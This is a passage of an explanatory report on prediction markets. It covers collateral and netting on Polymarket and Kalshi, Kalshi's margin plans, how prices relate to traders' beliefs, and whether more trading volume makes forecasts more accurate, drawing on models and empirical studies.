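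The escrow has fallen from $2 to $1, but the amount each trader can win or lose has not changed. A chart of the escrow would show this as money leaving the market. A dashboard that counted each candidate's contracts separately, at $1 each, would show more open interest than there is money in escrow. Comparisons of open interest over time, or between an election with ten candidates and a yes-or-no question, therefore depend partly on how many traders have used the netting option.

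Netting was possible in a large share of Polymarket's trading. Mancino and colleagues counted $28.41 billion in takers' cash from January 2024 to March 2026, of which $12.14 billion, or 43%, came from negative-risk markets. The proportion of collateral that traders actually released could be much smaller or larger.

Netting is safe only if no more than one outcome can count as true. Saguillo and colleagues describe a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners. Polymarket's framework allowed only one outcome to count as true. Had both counted, a trader holding NO on each player would have received nothing, and the dollar supposedly certain to come back would already have been paid out.

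Exchanges also net positions only across markets that their systems treat as linked. If a football team wins by at least two goals, it must also win the match. Someone who buys YES on a win for 60 cents and NO on a win by two or more for 70 cents will get back at least $1 of her $1.30. But if the exchange lists these as unrelated markets, it locks up the full $1.30. Saguillo and colleagues used a large language model to search for such dependent markets because comparing every combination of outcomes by hand was impractical. Calculating the money at risk across an exchange requires finding these links and knowing which traders hold offsetting positions in the linked markets.

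### The move towards margin

Professional traders want to deposit less than their maximum loss. Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Pushes Prediction Markets Into Derivatives Territory With Margin Plans* explains that a hedge fund could then spread its capital over more positions.

US regulators had based their treatment of these contracts on full collateral. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists letters from 2025 in which CFTC staff excused Kalshi, CME and the smaller exchange Railbird from some swap-reporting rules, each time for fully collateralised contracts. In May 2026 the staff offered the same relief to every licensed exchange. Willkie Farr & Gallagher list full collateral among its conditions, so a margined contract would not qualify.

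The final rule of November 2026 replaces these letters. It again limits the alternative reporting system to certain fully collateralised contracts, according to the CFTC announcement reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

Kalshi has prepared for margin in stages. Kalshi (2026) told the CFTC in a comment letter that it then offered only fully collateralised event contracts. In March, its affiliate Kinetic Markets obtained a licence as a futures commission merchant, the type of broker that can hold customers' margin. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) adds that Kalshi still needed the CFTC to approve changes to its rulebooks.

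Kalshi asked the CFTC for permission in September. Its plan would let a few large traders post less than full collateral on some contracts, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, reports that the plan excludes sport, culture and contracts on what someone will say, but leaves in subjects such as elections and commodity prices. Since sport provides most of Kalshi's trading, most of its contracts would stay fully collateralised. Kalshi's plan was a request, and the approval that Katten reported in the summer was for a platform it did not name.

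Kalshi's clearing house already handles margin for perpetual futures. Markets Media's *Kalshi Klear Completes Default Simulation on a Weekend* (2026) describes an August rehearsal for a trader's default, which full collateral would have made impossible. In November the clearing house announced that it would accept US government debt as initial margin; its 2025 rules had allowed only dollars. *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* (Srinivasan, 2026) connects this change with plans for perpetual futures on individual shares.

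### What margin would do to open interest

Suppose Ben could buy his 100 NO contracts on 20% margin. He would deposit $14 instead of $70, while Ann still paid her $30 in full. Open interest would still be 100 contracts and the winner would still be due $100, but the clearing house would hold only $44. If the bill passed, the clearing house would have to collect the other $56 from Ben or his broker, or find it elsewhere.

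Margin calls would normally reduce this gap before settlement. If the price of NO fell to 45 cents over several weeks, Ben would lose $25, and the clearing house would ask him for more money along the way. But an event contract can also fall from 70 cents to zero in one step, when a court rules or a vote ends unexpectedly, which leaves the clearing house no time to collect more. Ben would still owe $56, four times his deposit, whereas under full collateral he could not owe anything.

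More generally, let *f* be the share of the full deposits that is due from traders on margin, and *m* the fraction of it they actually post. Before any margin calls, the money *D* behind an open interest of *Q* dollars is

*D* = *Q*[1 − *f*(1 − *m*)].

In the example, *f* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.2, which gives $44. If every trader paid in full, *f* would be zero and *D* would equal *Q*.

Margin would probably also raise open interest. Ben's original $70 would now be enough for 500 NO contracts instead of 100, and Katten expects margin to increase trading volume and liquidity. Open interest would still show what the exchange must pay at settlement, but the clearing house would have to publish its collateral separately for anyone to know how much traders had deposited.

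## What does the price of such a contract reveal about what traders believe?

When Ann bought 100 YES contracts at 30 cents, she showed that she thought the bill's chance was above 30%. But if $30 was all she had, she would have bought the same number whether she thought the chance was 35% or 95%. Full collateral limits each trader's position to what her deposit can cover, so the price depends on traders' budgets as well as their beliefs. How close the price comes to their average belief depends mainly on how much of their money they stake and how widely they disagree.

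### If traders stake everything

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what the price shows when traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit. A risk-neutral trader stakes her whole budget on whichever side she thinks is too cheap, however small the margin. Manski also assumes that each trader is too small to move the price and that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. In the simplest case, everyone has the same budget.

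Let π be the price of YES. A dollar buys 1/π YES contracts or 1/(1 − π) NO contracts. Let *s* be the share of traders who put the event's chance above π and therefore buy YES. Every YES needs a matching NO, so the market clears when

*s*/π = (1 − *s*)/(1 − π), which gives *s* = π.

At a price of 30 cents, 30 traders in every 100 put the chance above 30%, and 70 put it below. If each has $1, the first group buys 100 YES contracts and the second buys 100 NO contracts. The price shows how many traders are on each side of 30%, but nothing about how far from 30% their beliefs are. Two extreme cases give the limits on the average belief:

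| | 70 traders believe | 30 traders believe | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 0% | just over 30% | about 9% |
| Highest average | just under 30% | 100% | about 51% |

In general, the average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², a range whose midpoint is the price, π. At 50 cents the range is 25% to 75%, and at 5 cents it is 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski concludes that prices near zero or $1 are very informative about the average belief. The range is narrow in percentage points at those prices, but at 5 cents the upper limit is still 39 times the lower one.

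If traders' budgets differ, the same result holds when dollars are counted instead of traders. If one trader with $30 believes the probability is 31% and 70 traders with $1 each believe it is 5%, the price will be 30 cents.

Traders may also change their minds when they see the price. Manski shows that this leaves the price unchanged as long as nobody's belief crosses it. If the price is 30% and everyone's belief moves towards it from above or below, the average belief ends up closer to the price, but the same people still buy the same contracts.

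Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called an earlier version of Manski's paper "something of a red herring". Its argument was that advocates of these markets say the price predicts the event well, and never said it equals the average belief, and that Manski had not shown that another way of combining traders' information predicts better. This is a fair defence of prices as forecasts, which only data on outcomes can test, but it does not justify quoting a price of 30 cents as evidence that traders think the chance is 30%.

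### If traders stake only part of their money

Most people would not bet everything they own on a small advantage. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski with a model in which traders have logarithmic utility. Such a trader values equal percentage changes in wealth equally, so going from $100 to $200 is worth as much to her as going from $200 to $400. Losing everything would be infinitely bad, so she bets all her wealth only if she is certain of winning.

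A trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q* buys

*x* = *w*(*q* − π) / [π(1 − π)]

Suppose a trader maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she has wealth w and believes the event has probability q, then at price p for a contract that pays $1, she buys w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) YES contracts, where a negative number means that she buys NO. With $100 and a belief of 40%, she buys about 48 contracts at 30 cents, for $14.29. A risk-neutral trader with the same belief would spend the whole $100 on 333 contracts.

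Since YES and NO contracts exist in equal numbers, the values of *x* for all traders must add up to zero. This means that Σ *wᵢ*(*qᵢ* − π) = 0, and therefore

π = Σ *wᵢqᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

The price is the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Steven Gjerstad reached the same result independently in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2005).

The two models can give very different prices for the same beliefs. If 70 traders put the event's probability at just under 30% and 30 are certain it will happen, the price is 30 cents when everyone stakes all their money. Under logarithmic utility it is 51 cents, because at that price the 70 doubters stake only about 41% of their money while the other 30 still stake all of theirs.

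Wolfers and Zitzewitz also modelled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. Doubling the range widened the gap, but it stayed small for ordinary levels of caution. Traders less cautious than those with logarithmic utility push the price towards 50 cents, while more cautious traders push it away. The more cautious traders trade heavily only when they disagree strongly with the price, so extreme beliefs have more influence.

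Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore call Manski's model a worst case. Manski accepted in a postscript that different attitudes to risk give different results, and concluded that the price generally depends on traders' beliefs, budgets and risk preferences together.

### Evidence on beliefs and stakes

Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared market prices with what people said they believed in three settings.

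On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought he was the more likely winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which distributions of belief could produce both numbers. The average belief was between 54% and 59% under every attitude to risk they tried, including the one Manski assumed. This is an easy test because the models differ little when the price is near 50 cents.

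The second source was a free contest that rewarded honest estimates, in which about 1,320 players per game estimated each American football team's chance of winning. Market prices were close to the players' average estimate, and where they differed, the prices were further from 50 cents. This is consistent with cautious traders and contradicts the risk-neutral model, which usually predicts a gap in the other direction.

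The third, a Michigan survey, asked consumers how likely a stock fund was to rise by at least 10% in a year. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the assumed attitude to risk mattered more. Comparing the answers with stock option prices again suggested moderate caution.

The evidence favours Wolfers and Zitzewitz, but it is indirect because they did not observe the beliefs of the people whose trades set the price in any of these cases. They also excluded the 40% of football players who often answered 0% or 100%, but report that this made little difference.

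Newer data show that prices do not give every trader's view equal weight. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed Kalshi's anonymised records for the month before the 2024 presidential election. Customers who made a single trade put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris, while the price favoured Donald Trump. Those who made more than 5,000 trades produced 79% of all volume and put 64% of theirs in the main contract on Trump. These figures measure volume, which is not the same as wealth.

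A limit on stakes makes budgets more equal. In 2016, the exchange PredictIt allowed each trader only $850 per contract, so its most confident traders could not buy more after reaching that limit. Crane and Strumpf found that traders' positions on PredictIt followed their party registration more closely than positions on Kalshi followed local voting. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%.

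### Why an impossible event can cost 4 cents

Even if everyone agrees on the probability, the price can differ from it when settlement is far away. Suppose a contract settles in a year and its event is impossible, so NO will certainly pay $1. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, 96.2 cents will also grow to $1 by then, so nobody should pay more than that for NO. A bid for NO at 96.2 cents is an offer to sell YES at 3.8 cents. As long as someone is willing to buy YES at 3.8 cents, the price can stay there, implying a 3.8% probability when the true probability is zero.

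Betting against the event ties up 25 times as much money as betting on it, which is why traders do not push the price down to zero. The gap grows with the time to settlement:

| Time to settlement | Highest price for a certain NO | Matching YES price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.7¢ | 0.3¢ |
| 6 months | 98.1¢ | 1.9¢ |
| 1 year | 96.2¢ | 3.8¢ |
| 2 years | 92.5¢ | 7.5¢ |
| 4 years | 85.5¢ | 14.5¢ |

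*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at around 96 cents. Someone who bought NO at that price would have earned about 4.2%, but only by waiting most of the year.

One model treats the price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait until the contract pays out. This works for the nearly certain side of a contract but cannot hold for both sides at once. If YES and NO both sold at a discount, a pair would cost less than $1, and traders would buy pairs and immediately redeem them for $1. So when the likely side trades below its probability, the unlikely side trades above its own, and both prices move towards 50 cents. This is one possible cause of the favourite–longshot bias.

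Gebele and Matthes tested the idea on Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more. These contracts won more often than their prices implied, and the difference grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days to settlement. Correcting for an estimated discount of 3.1% to 6.9% a year removed 48% to 88% of that growth, but reduced the overall forecasting error (the Brier score) by less than 1% at every horizon. However, they had excluded markets in which a nearly certain price later reversed sharply. Contracts further from settlement have more time to reverse, so the exclusion may have exaggerated how much the difference grew with time.

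Polymarket's netting option makes the discount smaller for elections with many candidates, because traders get most of their money back early.

### Interest on positions

Exchanges can also reduce the gap by paying interest on money in open positions. Kalshi has done so since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US customers whose monthly balance averages at least $250. Polymarket's terms from March 2026 offer 4.00%, paid from the company's own funds, but only on a list of long-running events such as the 2028 presidential election. Both companies can change the rate at any time.

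At Kalshi's interest rate, the buyer of a NO contract that is certain to win receives about $1.035 after a year. If she could earn 4% elsewhere, she would pay up to 99.5 cents for it, and the YES on an impossible event could fall to about half a cent. A trader who expects 10% from stocks would want a bigger discount on the NO.

Interest also does not fully compensate someone who may lose the bet, because both exchanges calculate it on a position's current market value. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents. If the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she paid.

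Few long-running markets have settled since these schemes began, so Maresca simulated them with traders played by a large language model. In each of 400 sessions, ten traders could invest elsewhere or trade a contract on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Without interest, lengthening the time to settlement from four days to two years increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, whereas theory predicted about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the increase and raised the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

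The error may be small partly because Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, having found that they rarely traded in trial runs. Human traders may also respond differently. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This is what one would expect if interest helps, but the two exchanges also differ in their fees, users and settlement rules.

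### Fees, price steps and settlement wording

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which uses Kalshi's prices to study expectations about the economy, adds trading costs and outdated quotes to the reasons a price may differ from a probability. In the earlier order book, a taker could buy YES for 30 cents or NO for 72, so she would expect a profit only if she put the chance of YES above 30% or below 28%. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, she would expect no profit from either if she put the chance between 27% and 31%.

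Actual fees vary by exchange and subject. Sacra's *Polymarket at $375M/year* estimates that they average about 0.3% of volume on Polymarket, roughly a quarter of Kalshi's rate. Polymarket charges nothing on geopolitical markets. Risk can also move the price. A company that would lose money if the bill passed might pay 33 cents for YES as insurance, even if it thought the chance was 30%.

The minimum price step also limits how accurately prices can show very small probabilities. If the best bid for NO is 99.9 cents and the best offer is $1, the midpoint is 99.95 cents, which implies a 0.05% chance of YES even when the event is impossible. The midpoint can be the same for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

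The contract's wording matters more when people may dispute the result. A trader who is certain that an event has happened, but sees a 10% chance that the ruling will go against her, should pay no more than 90 cents for YES. The price then combines the probability of the event with the probability of a particular ruling, as it did when traders argued over whether Zelensky had worn a suit.

A deadline can mislead readers in a similar way. Fan and colleagues recorded the prices of several Polymarket contracts on a US strike on Iran one week before the strike took place on 28 February 2026. The contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, while those for a strike by 31 March and by 31 December cost 63 and 75 cents. Someone who saw only the first price could have concluded that traders thought a strike was unlikely, when they mainly doubted that it would come so soon.

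### Confidence and independent evidence

A price of 50 cents alone does not show whether traders all agree that the chance is 50% or are split into two equal groups, each nearly certain of opposite outcomes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried to infer the spread of beliefs about Bush's re-election from the price and the polls together. Their estimates imply a standard deviation of about 11 to more than 25 percentage points, depending on the assumed attitude to risk and the form of the distribution.

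The price also doesn't show how firmly each trader holds her view. She might put a coin toss at 50% because she knows the coin is fair, and an obscure court case at 50% because she knows nothing about it. One news report could change her mind about the case. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) proposes measuring the volatility of prices separately from their level, which would show how much opinions have been moving. But a price can be steady because traders hold firm views, because no news has arrived, or because nobody is trading.

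Volume does not measure the quality of traders' evidence either. In the logarithmic model, traders who agree with the price do not trade, however good their evidence is, but two badly informed groups who disagree can trade a great deal.

The amount of independent evidence behind a price is just as hard to see. In Maresca's simulation, each of the ten traders saw 200 random draws from the event's true probability, so together they had 2,000. If all ten had seen the same 200 draws, the price could have been the same. For an event with a true probability of 5%, the typical error of an estimate is about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 draws and 1.5 points with 200. In a real market, the traders may have done separate research or all read the same poll.

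## Does more trading make the price more informative?

More trading makes a price more informative only if it brings in knowledge that the price did not already reflect. In the standard model of informed trading, doubling uninformed trading does not change how informative the price is. Evidence from real exchanges is harder to interpret, because heavily and lightly traded questions differ in how hard they are to forecast.

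### Why private information alone does not cause trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions even people who have learned something about an event will not bet on it, because anyone willing to take the other side probably knows something too.

Applied to Ann and Ben, their example has five possible situations:

| Situation | Probability of the situation | Chance of the event | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
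|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true situation is 3, and Ann can buy YES from the exchange at 50 cents if Ben buys NO at 50 cents. Ann knows the situation is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of YES at 67%. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance at 33%. Both therefore want to bet at these prices.

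They change their minds if each considers why the other would accept. In situation 1, Ben would refuse because he would know that YES is likely to win. So if Ann knew only that the situation was 1 or 2, Ben's acceptance would mean that it was 2, where YES has a 25% chance, and she should refuse. She should also refuse in situation 5, so she accepts only in 3 or 4. Ben can work this out, so if he knew only that the situation was 4 or 5, her acceptance would mean that it was 4, where YES has a 75% chance, and he should refuse too. The bet can then take place only in situation 3, where the chance is 50% and neither expects to gain, so they won't bet if they dislike risk even slightly.

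The general theorem assumes four conditions. First, traders do not enjoy risk for its own sake. Second, before the private information arrives, no trade could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Third, traders agree on how to interpret the information, even if they start with different views of the event's probability. Fourth, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

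People trade in practice because these conditions fail. Some trade to hedge a risk. Two traders may read the same poll differently, or each may think their own information is better. Others trade for fun or out of loyalty to a team, without considering what the other side knows. An informed trader can profit by trading with any of these people.

Milgrom and Stokey also show that prices can reveal all the traders' private information even when trading volume is zero. Everyone adjusts the price at which they would trade until no trade is worth making.

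### Kyle's model of informed trading

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much information reaches the price when one informed trader can hide among noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The asset's true value *v* has a normal distribution with mean *p₀* and variance Σ (a single number here, not a sum). Trading takes place in two steps:

1. The informed trader, who knows *v*, orders *x* units, with a negative number meaning a sale. Noise traders order *u* units in total, which has mean zero and variance σ² and is unrelated to *v*.
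2. Market makers observe only the total, *x* + *u*. They set the price *p* equal to the expected value of the asset given that total, so they break even on average.

In equilibrium,

*x* = β(*v* − *p₀*), with β = σ/√Σ,

*p* = *p₀* + λ(*x* + *u*), with λ = √Σ/(2σ).

The number λ is the price impact of each unit in the total order. The informed trader knows that a larger order will give her a worse price. Her expected profit is (*v* − *p₀* − λ*x*)*x*, which is highest when *x* = (*v* − *p₀*)/(2λ), so β = 1/(2λ). The market makers' best estimate of the value from the total order requires λ = βΣ/(β²Σ + σ²). Solving these two equations gives the values above. (The theorem as printed has 2 in place of ½ in the formula for λ, but the proof gives ½.)

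Once the market makers have set the price, the remaining variance of the value is Σ/2. Half of the uncertainty has gone, and σ does not appear in the result. Suppose that an asset has an expected value of 50 cents, with a standard deviation of 20 cents, and compare two levels of noise:

| | σ = 1,000 contracts | σ = 2,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Informed order if the true value is 60¢ | 500 | 1,000 |
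| Net order that moves the price by 1¢ | 100 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of the value after trading | 14.1¢ | 14.1¢ |
| Informed trader's expected profit | $100 | $200 |

With twice as much noise trading, a given order is weaker evidence that someone knows something, so market makers move the price half as far. The informed trader can then trade twice as much. The two effects cancel exactly, so expected trading doubles but the price is no more informative than before.

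Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which both rules are linear. *The One-Period Gaussian Kyle Model Has Exactly One Equilibrium* (2026) rules out any others.

The same is true of Kyle's version with continuous trading until a known announcement date. The informed trader reveals her knowledge gradually, and the price reflects all of it by the end, however much noise trading there is. The known date matters. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* points out that an informed trader who doesn't know when the announcement will come has no deadline for using up her advantage, so it is unclear whether she will ever fully reveal what she knows. Many prediction contracts have the same uncertainty about timing. For example, a contract on whether an event will happen before December may settle early, because the event could happen at any time before then.

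### How noise can still help, or hurt

Kyle assumes that someone is informed. If becoming informed costs money, noise traders can make the price more accurate because their losses can fund the research. In the example above, a trader who must spend $150 to learn the true value would lose $50 on average with the lower level of noise and gain $50 with the higher one. She would do the research, and the price would reflect it, only in the noisier market. If the noise increased further, several informed traders might enter and compete to trade on what they know.

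Noise can also make prices less informative. Kyle notes that his result assumes the informed trader is indifferent to risk. A cautious trader would not double her order when noise doubled, so the price would reflect less of her information. Full collateral could have a similar effect, because a trader who has already staked all her money cannot increase her order.

The exact figure of one half does not carry over to prediction markets either, because it assumes a normally distributed value, and a binary contract is worth either $0 or $1. When the possible values and the possible noise orders are both finite in number, the informed trader generally has to choose her order partly at random so that market makers cannot deduce what she knows. The model is therefore a reason not to assume that volume makes prices more informative, but it does not estimate how informative a given market's price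 is.

### Why busy markets are hard to compare with quiet ones

The obvious test, checking whether markets with more volume have smaller forecasting errors, can mislead even if every price is perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means that contracts priced at 30 cents pay out 30% of the time, and likewise for every other price.

The usual measure of error, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the price and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At a correct price *p*, the expected squared gap is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a close presidential race at 50 cents and 0.0475 for an unlikely event at 5 cents. Volume will therefore appear to make forecasts worse if close races attract more trading, or better if people trade more heavily on favourites.

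A second problem is that most of the volume can come after the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade at 50 cents before a decision, and 90,000 trade at 98 cents after reliable reports that the event will happen. If it does happen, the average gap between price and outcome, weighted by contracts, is 6.8 cents, but the gap before the news was 50 cents. The later trades did nothing to improve the earlier price. Wash trades also add volume without adding information.

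### Polymarket's most heavily traded markets

Mancino and colleagues studied Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets by cash volume to see whether money goes to accurate markets or merely to popular ones. They gave each market an attention score, the average of its percentile ranks for cash volume, number of transactions and number of active wallets. They measured error as the absolute gap between the YES price and the outcome, seven days before settlement. The 679 markets with usable data fall into four groups:

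| Attention | Error seven days before | Markets | Share of volume | Average error, seven days before | Average error, one day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.25 or less | 152 | 41.2% | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Top quarter | Above 0.25 | 19 | 22.1% | 0.548 | 0.293 |
| Other | 0.25 or less | 363 | 27.0% | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Other | Above 0.25 | 145 | 9.8% | 0.545 | 0.322 |

Markets with an error of 0.25 or less account for 68.2% of the volume. Mancino and colleagues call them well calibrated and conclude that Polymarket works mainly as a way of gathering information.

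However, the gap between one price and one outcome does not measure calibration. Even a correct price *p* has an expected gap of 2*p*(1 − *p*). A week before the 2024 election, the contract on a Trump victory cost 66.7 cents. If that price was exactly right, the expected gap was 0.44. The actual gap was 0.333 because Trump won, and it would have been 0.667 if he had lost, so the market would have failed the 0.25 test either way.

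The same is true of every contract priced between 25 and 75 cents, but a contract at 95 cents passes whenever the favourite wins. The test therefore mostly separates questions that were nearly settled a week in advance from questions that were still open. It also guarantees a low average error in the passing groups, since no market in them can have an error above 0.25. Their averages of about 0.03 mean that prices differed from the final payout by about 3 cents on average. To test calibration, one would collect many contracts priced at about 67 cents and check whether about two thirds of them paid out.

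Some markets in the failing groups had prices far from the outcome. A week beforehand, a YES contract on Ali Khamenei being out of power in Iran by 28 February cost 1.9 cents, and the event happened. But events whose contracts are correctly priced at 2 cents should happen 2% of the time, so a single surprise is not evidence of a bad price.

Of the markets in the top quarter for attention, 89% passed the test, compared with 71% of the others. The order reverses when markets are weighted by volume, with 65% of the volume in high-attention markets in ones that passed, compared with 73% for the others. The reversal comes from four contracts on the winner and the popular vote in the 2024 presidential race, which make up 79% of the volume in the 19 high-attention markets that failed. Without those four, about 90% of the volume in high-attention markets would be in ones that passed.

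Neither count shows how trading affected accuracy. The attention score covers a market's whole life, including the last seven days, and trades in those days cannot have influenced a price recorded before them. Mancino and colleagues also warn that the 68.2% applies only to Polymarket's deepest markets, where information is most likely to reach the price.

### Spreads, one-sided trading and errors

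Qin and Yang looked for features of trading that correlate with accurate prices in 1,019 Polymarket markets. They averaged the squared error over each market's life and compared it with several measures of how people traded, adjusting for subject, average price and number of trades.

The number of trades had no statistically significant relationship with error. Markets with wider bid–ask spreads had lower errors. A 1-cent increase in the estimated spread was associated with a Brier score about 0.041 lower, which is a large difference given that a constant price of 50 cents scores 0.25. Errors were higher where trading was more one-sided, meaning that takers mostly bought or mostly sold within each batch of trades. An increase of 0.1 in one-sidedness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a Brier score about 0.020 higher.

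The result on spreads is surprising, because wide spreads make it expensive to trade on information. Qin and Yang argue that casual traders avoid markets with wide spreads and leave them to specialists, while popular markets with narrow spreads attract people who trade on sentiment. If this selection explains the result, wide spreads do not themselves improve the forecast, so an exchange could not make its prices more accurate by widening them.

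The explanation is plausible, but the regression does not test it, because it contains no measure of who the traders were. The questions may also have differed in difficulty. A linear adjustment for average price cannot correct for this, because expected squared error is highest at 50 cents and low near both $0 and $1. Qin and Yang report values of the one-sided trading measure for only three of their eight subject categories, all close to the maximum, and call that result indicative.

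The same study also tested whether trades that look informed really are. In resolved markets, 50.2% of all trades were on the side that eventually won. The figure was 52.3% for the first large trades in a market, defined as trades of at least $100 that were bigger than 90% of that market's trades. Runs of three or more large trades in the same direction did no better than the average trade. These figures don't measure profit, since a 5-cent contract usually loses even when it is good value, but they suggest that trade size is only a weak sign of knowledge.

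### Liquidity and accuracy at TradeSports

Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, tests this more carefully, using order books and trades recorded about every half hour on an older exchange, TradeSports, from March 2003 to October 2006. The contracts were on single sports events and on a day's movement in a stock index. They settled within a day, so their prices included almost no discount for waiting. Tetlock measured liquidity by the spread, the number of contracts on offer near the best price, and the volume traded so far.

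Prices on liquid contracts were no better calibrated than prices on illiquid ones. Across the exchange, prices showed a slight favourite–longshot bias, with likely outcomes returning about 1.2 cents more per $1 contract than unlikely ones. The bias was just as large in liquid markets, and larger in some comparisons.

Tetlock then asked whether liquidity improves resolution, which is how well prices separate events that will happen from those that won't. If prices are well calibrated, resolution is better when they are closer to $0 or $1. Simply comparing resolution at high and low liquidity could be misleading, because market makers withdraw their offers when they expect news, so low liquidity may come just before prices move towards the outcome.

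To get round this, Tetlock used changes in liquidity that were unrelated to the event. When TradeSports customers were busy with sports contracts, financial contracts became less liquid, perhaps because some financial traders were distracted. A basketball game does not affect the Dow Jones index, so any resulting change in financial prices should reflect the loss of liquidity. The study made the same comparison between unrelated sports.

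Greater liquidity was associated with less decisive prices, meaning prices closer to 50 cents, in all six comparisons, and the association was statistically significant in four. The effect was largest in financial contracts, where a contract that would trade at 75 cents with a 2-cent spread would trade at about 83 cents with a 4-cent spread.

This conclusion relies on two assumptions. The first is that sports trading is unrelated to how settled the day's index result is. Tetlock tried to ensure this by adjusting for the hour and the day of the week. The second is that prices are equally well calibrated at different levels of liquidity, because otherwise a price of 83 cents could be too high rather than more informative. The calibration results support the second assumption.

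Tetlock's explanation is that some makers left their offers in place when news arrived, and the price could not move fully until takers had used up those offers. During games and trading sessions, takers who traded just after a burst of activity earned slightly more than 1% of the contract's payout on average, at the makers' expense. Before the event began, when there was little news, makers earned about 1%, and their offers kept prices from overreacting to uninformed trades. Liquidity therefore improved prices then, but slowed their adjustment when news arrived.

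Whether this still happens depends on how quickly market makers now withdraw outdated offers. Professional firms with automated systems do much of the market making on Kalshi and Polymarket, and they may be less likely than the traders of 2003–2006 to leave such offers in place.

### Changing the market while keeping the question fixed

An experiment could remove the problem of difficulty by adding uninformed trades to randomly chosen markets and comparing their later accuracy with that of the rest. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a related experiment that randomised prices rather than volume. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users could then donate their winnings to charity, they bought enough YES to raise the price by 5 percentage points, enough NO to lower it by 5 points, or did nothing.

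Traders reversed part of these random price changes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. If they had known what each price should be, they would quickly have reversed the whole change. A smaller follow-up, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that some traders treated the new price as information. An uninformed trade can therefore have a lasting effect on the forecast.

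Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more volume, or a matching market on another site. This is some evidence that activity protects a price from random errors. But volume was not randomly assigned, so prices in the busier markets may have been harder to move because the questions were familiar or other forecasts were easy to find.

Polymarket introduced fees in stages in 2026, which offers another possible test. Qin and Yang found that spreads widened by about 0.8 cents after fees began and that trading became more one-sided, as one would expect if casual traders left. Their before-and-after comparison does not include forecast accuracy, so it does not show whether prices became more or less accurate.

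*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) proposes similar comparisons for programmes that pay market makers to post offers. Dalen hypothesises that such programmes reduce trading costs more than they improve forecasts, but has tested the method only on simulated data, in which the size of each effect was chosen in advance.

### Spread, depth and price impact

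Volume is also a poor guide to how hard it is to push a price away from where informed traders would put it. Kyle divides liquidity into three properties: tightness, the cost of buying and quickly selling again; depth, the size of the order needed to move the price by a given amount; and resiliency, the speed at which the price recovers from an uninformed trade. The Manifold experiment measured resiliency. Spreads show tightness, and order books show depth.

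In the earlier order book, with YES bid at 28 cents and on sale at 30, the midpoint is 29 cents. Suppose Ann buys at 30. By the definitions in Dalen, the effective spread is twice the distance from the midpoint, or 2 cents. The realised spread uses the midpoint some time later, and the difference between the two measures how far the price moved against the market maker:

| Midpoint five minutes later | Effective spread | Realised spread | Difference |
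|---|---|---|---|
| 29¢ | 2¢ | 2¢ | 0¢ |
| 29.5¢ | 2¢ | 1¢ | 1¢ |
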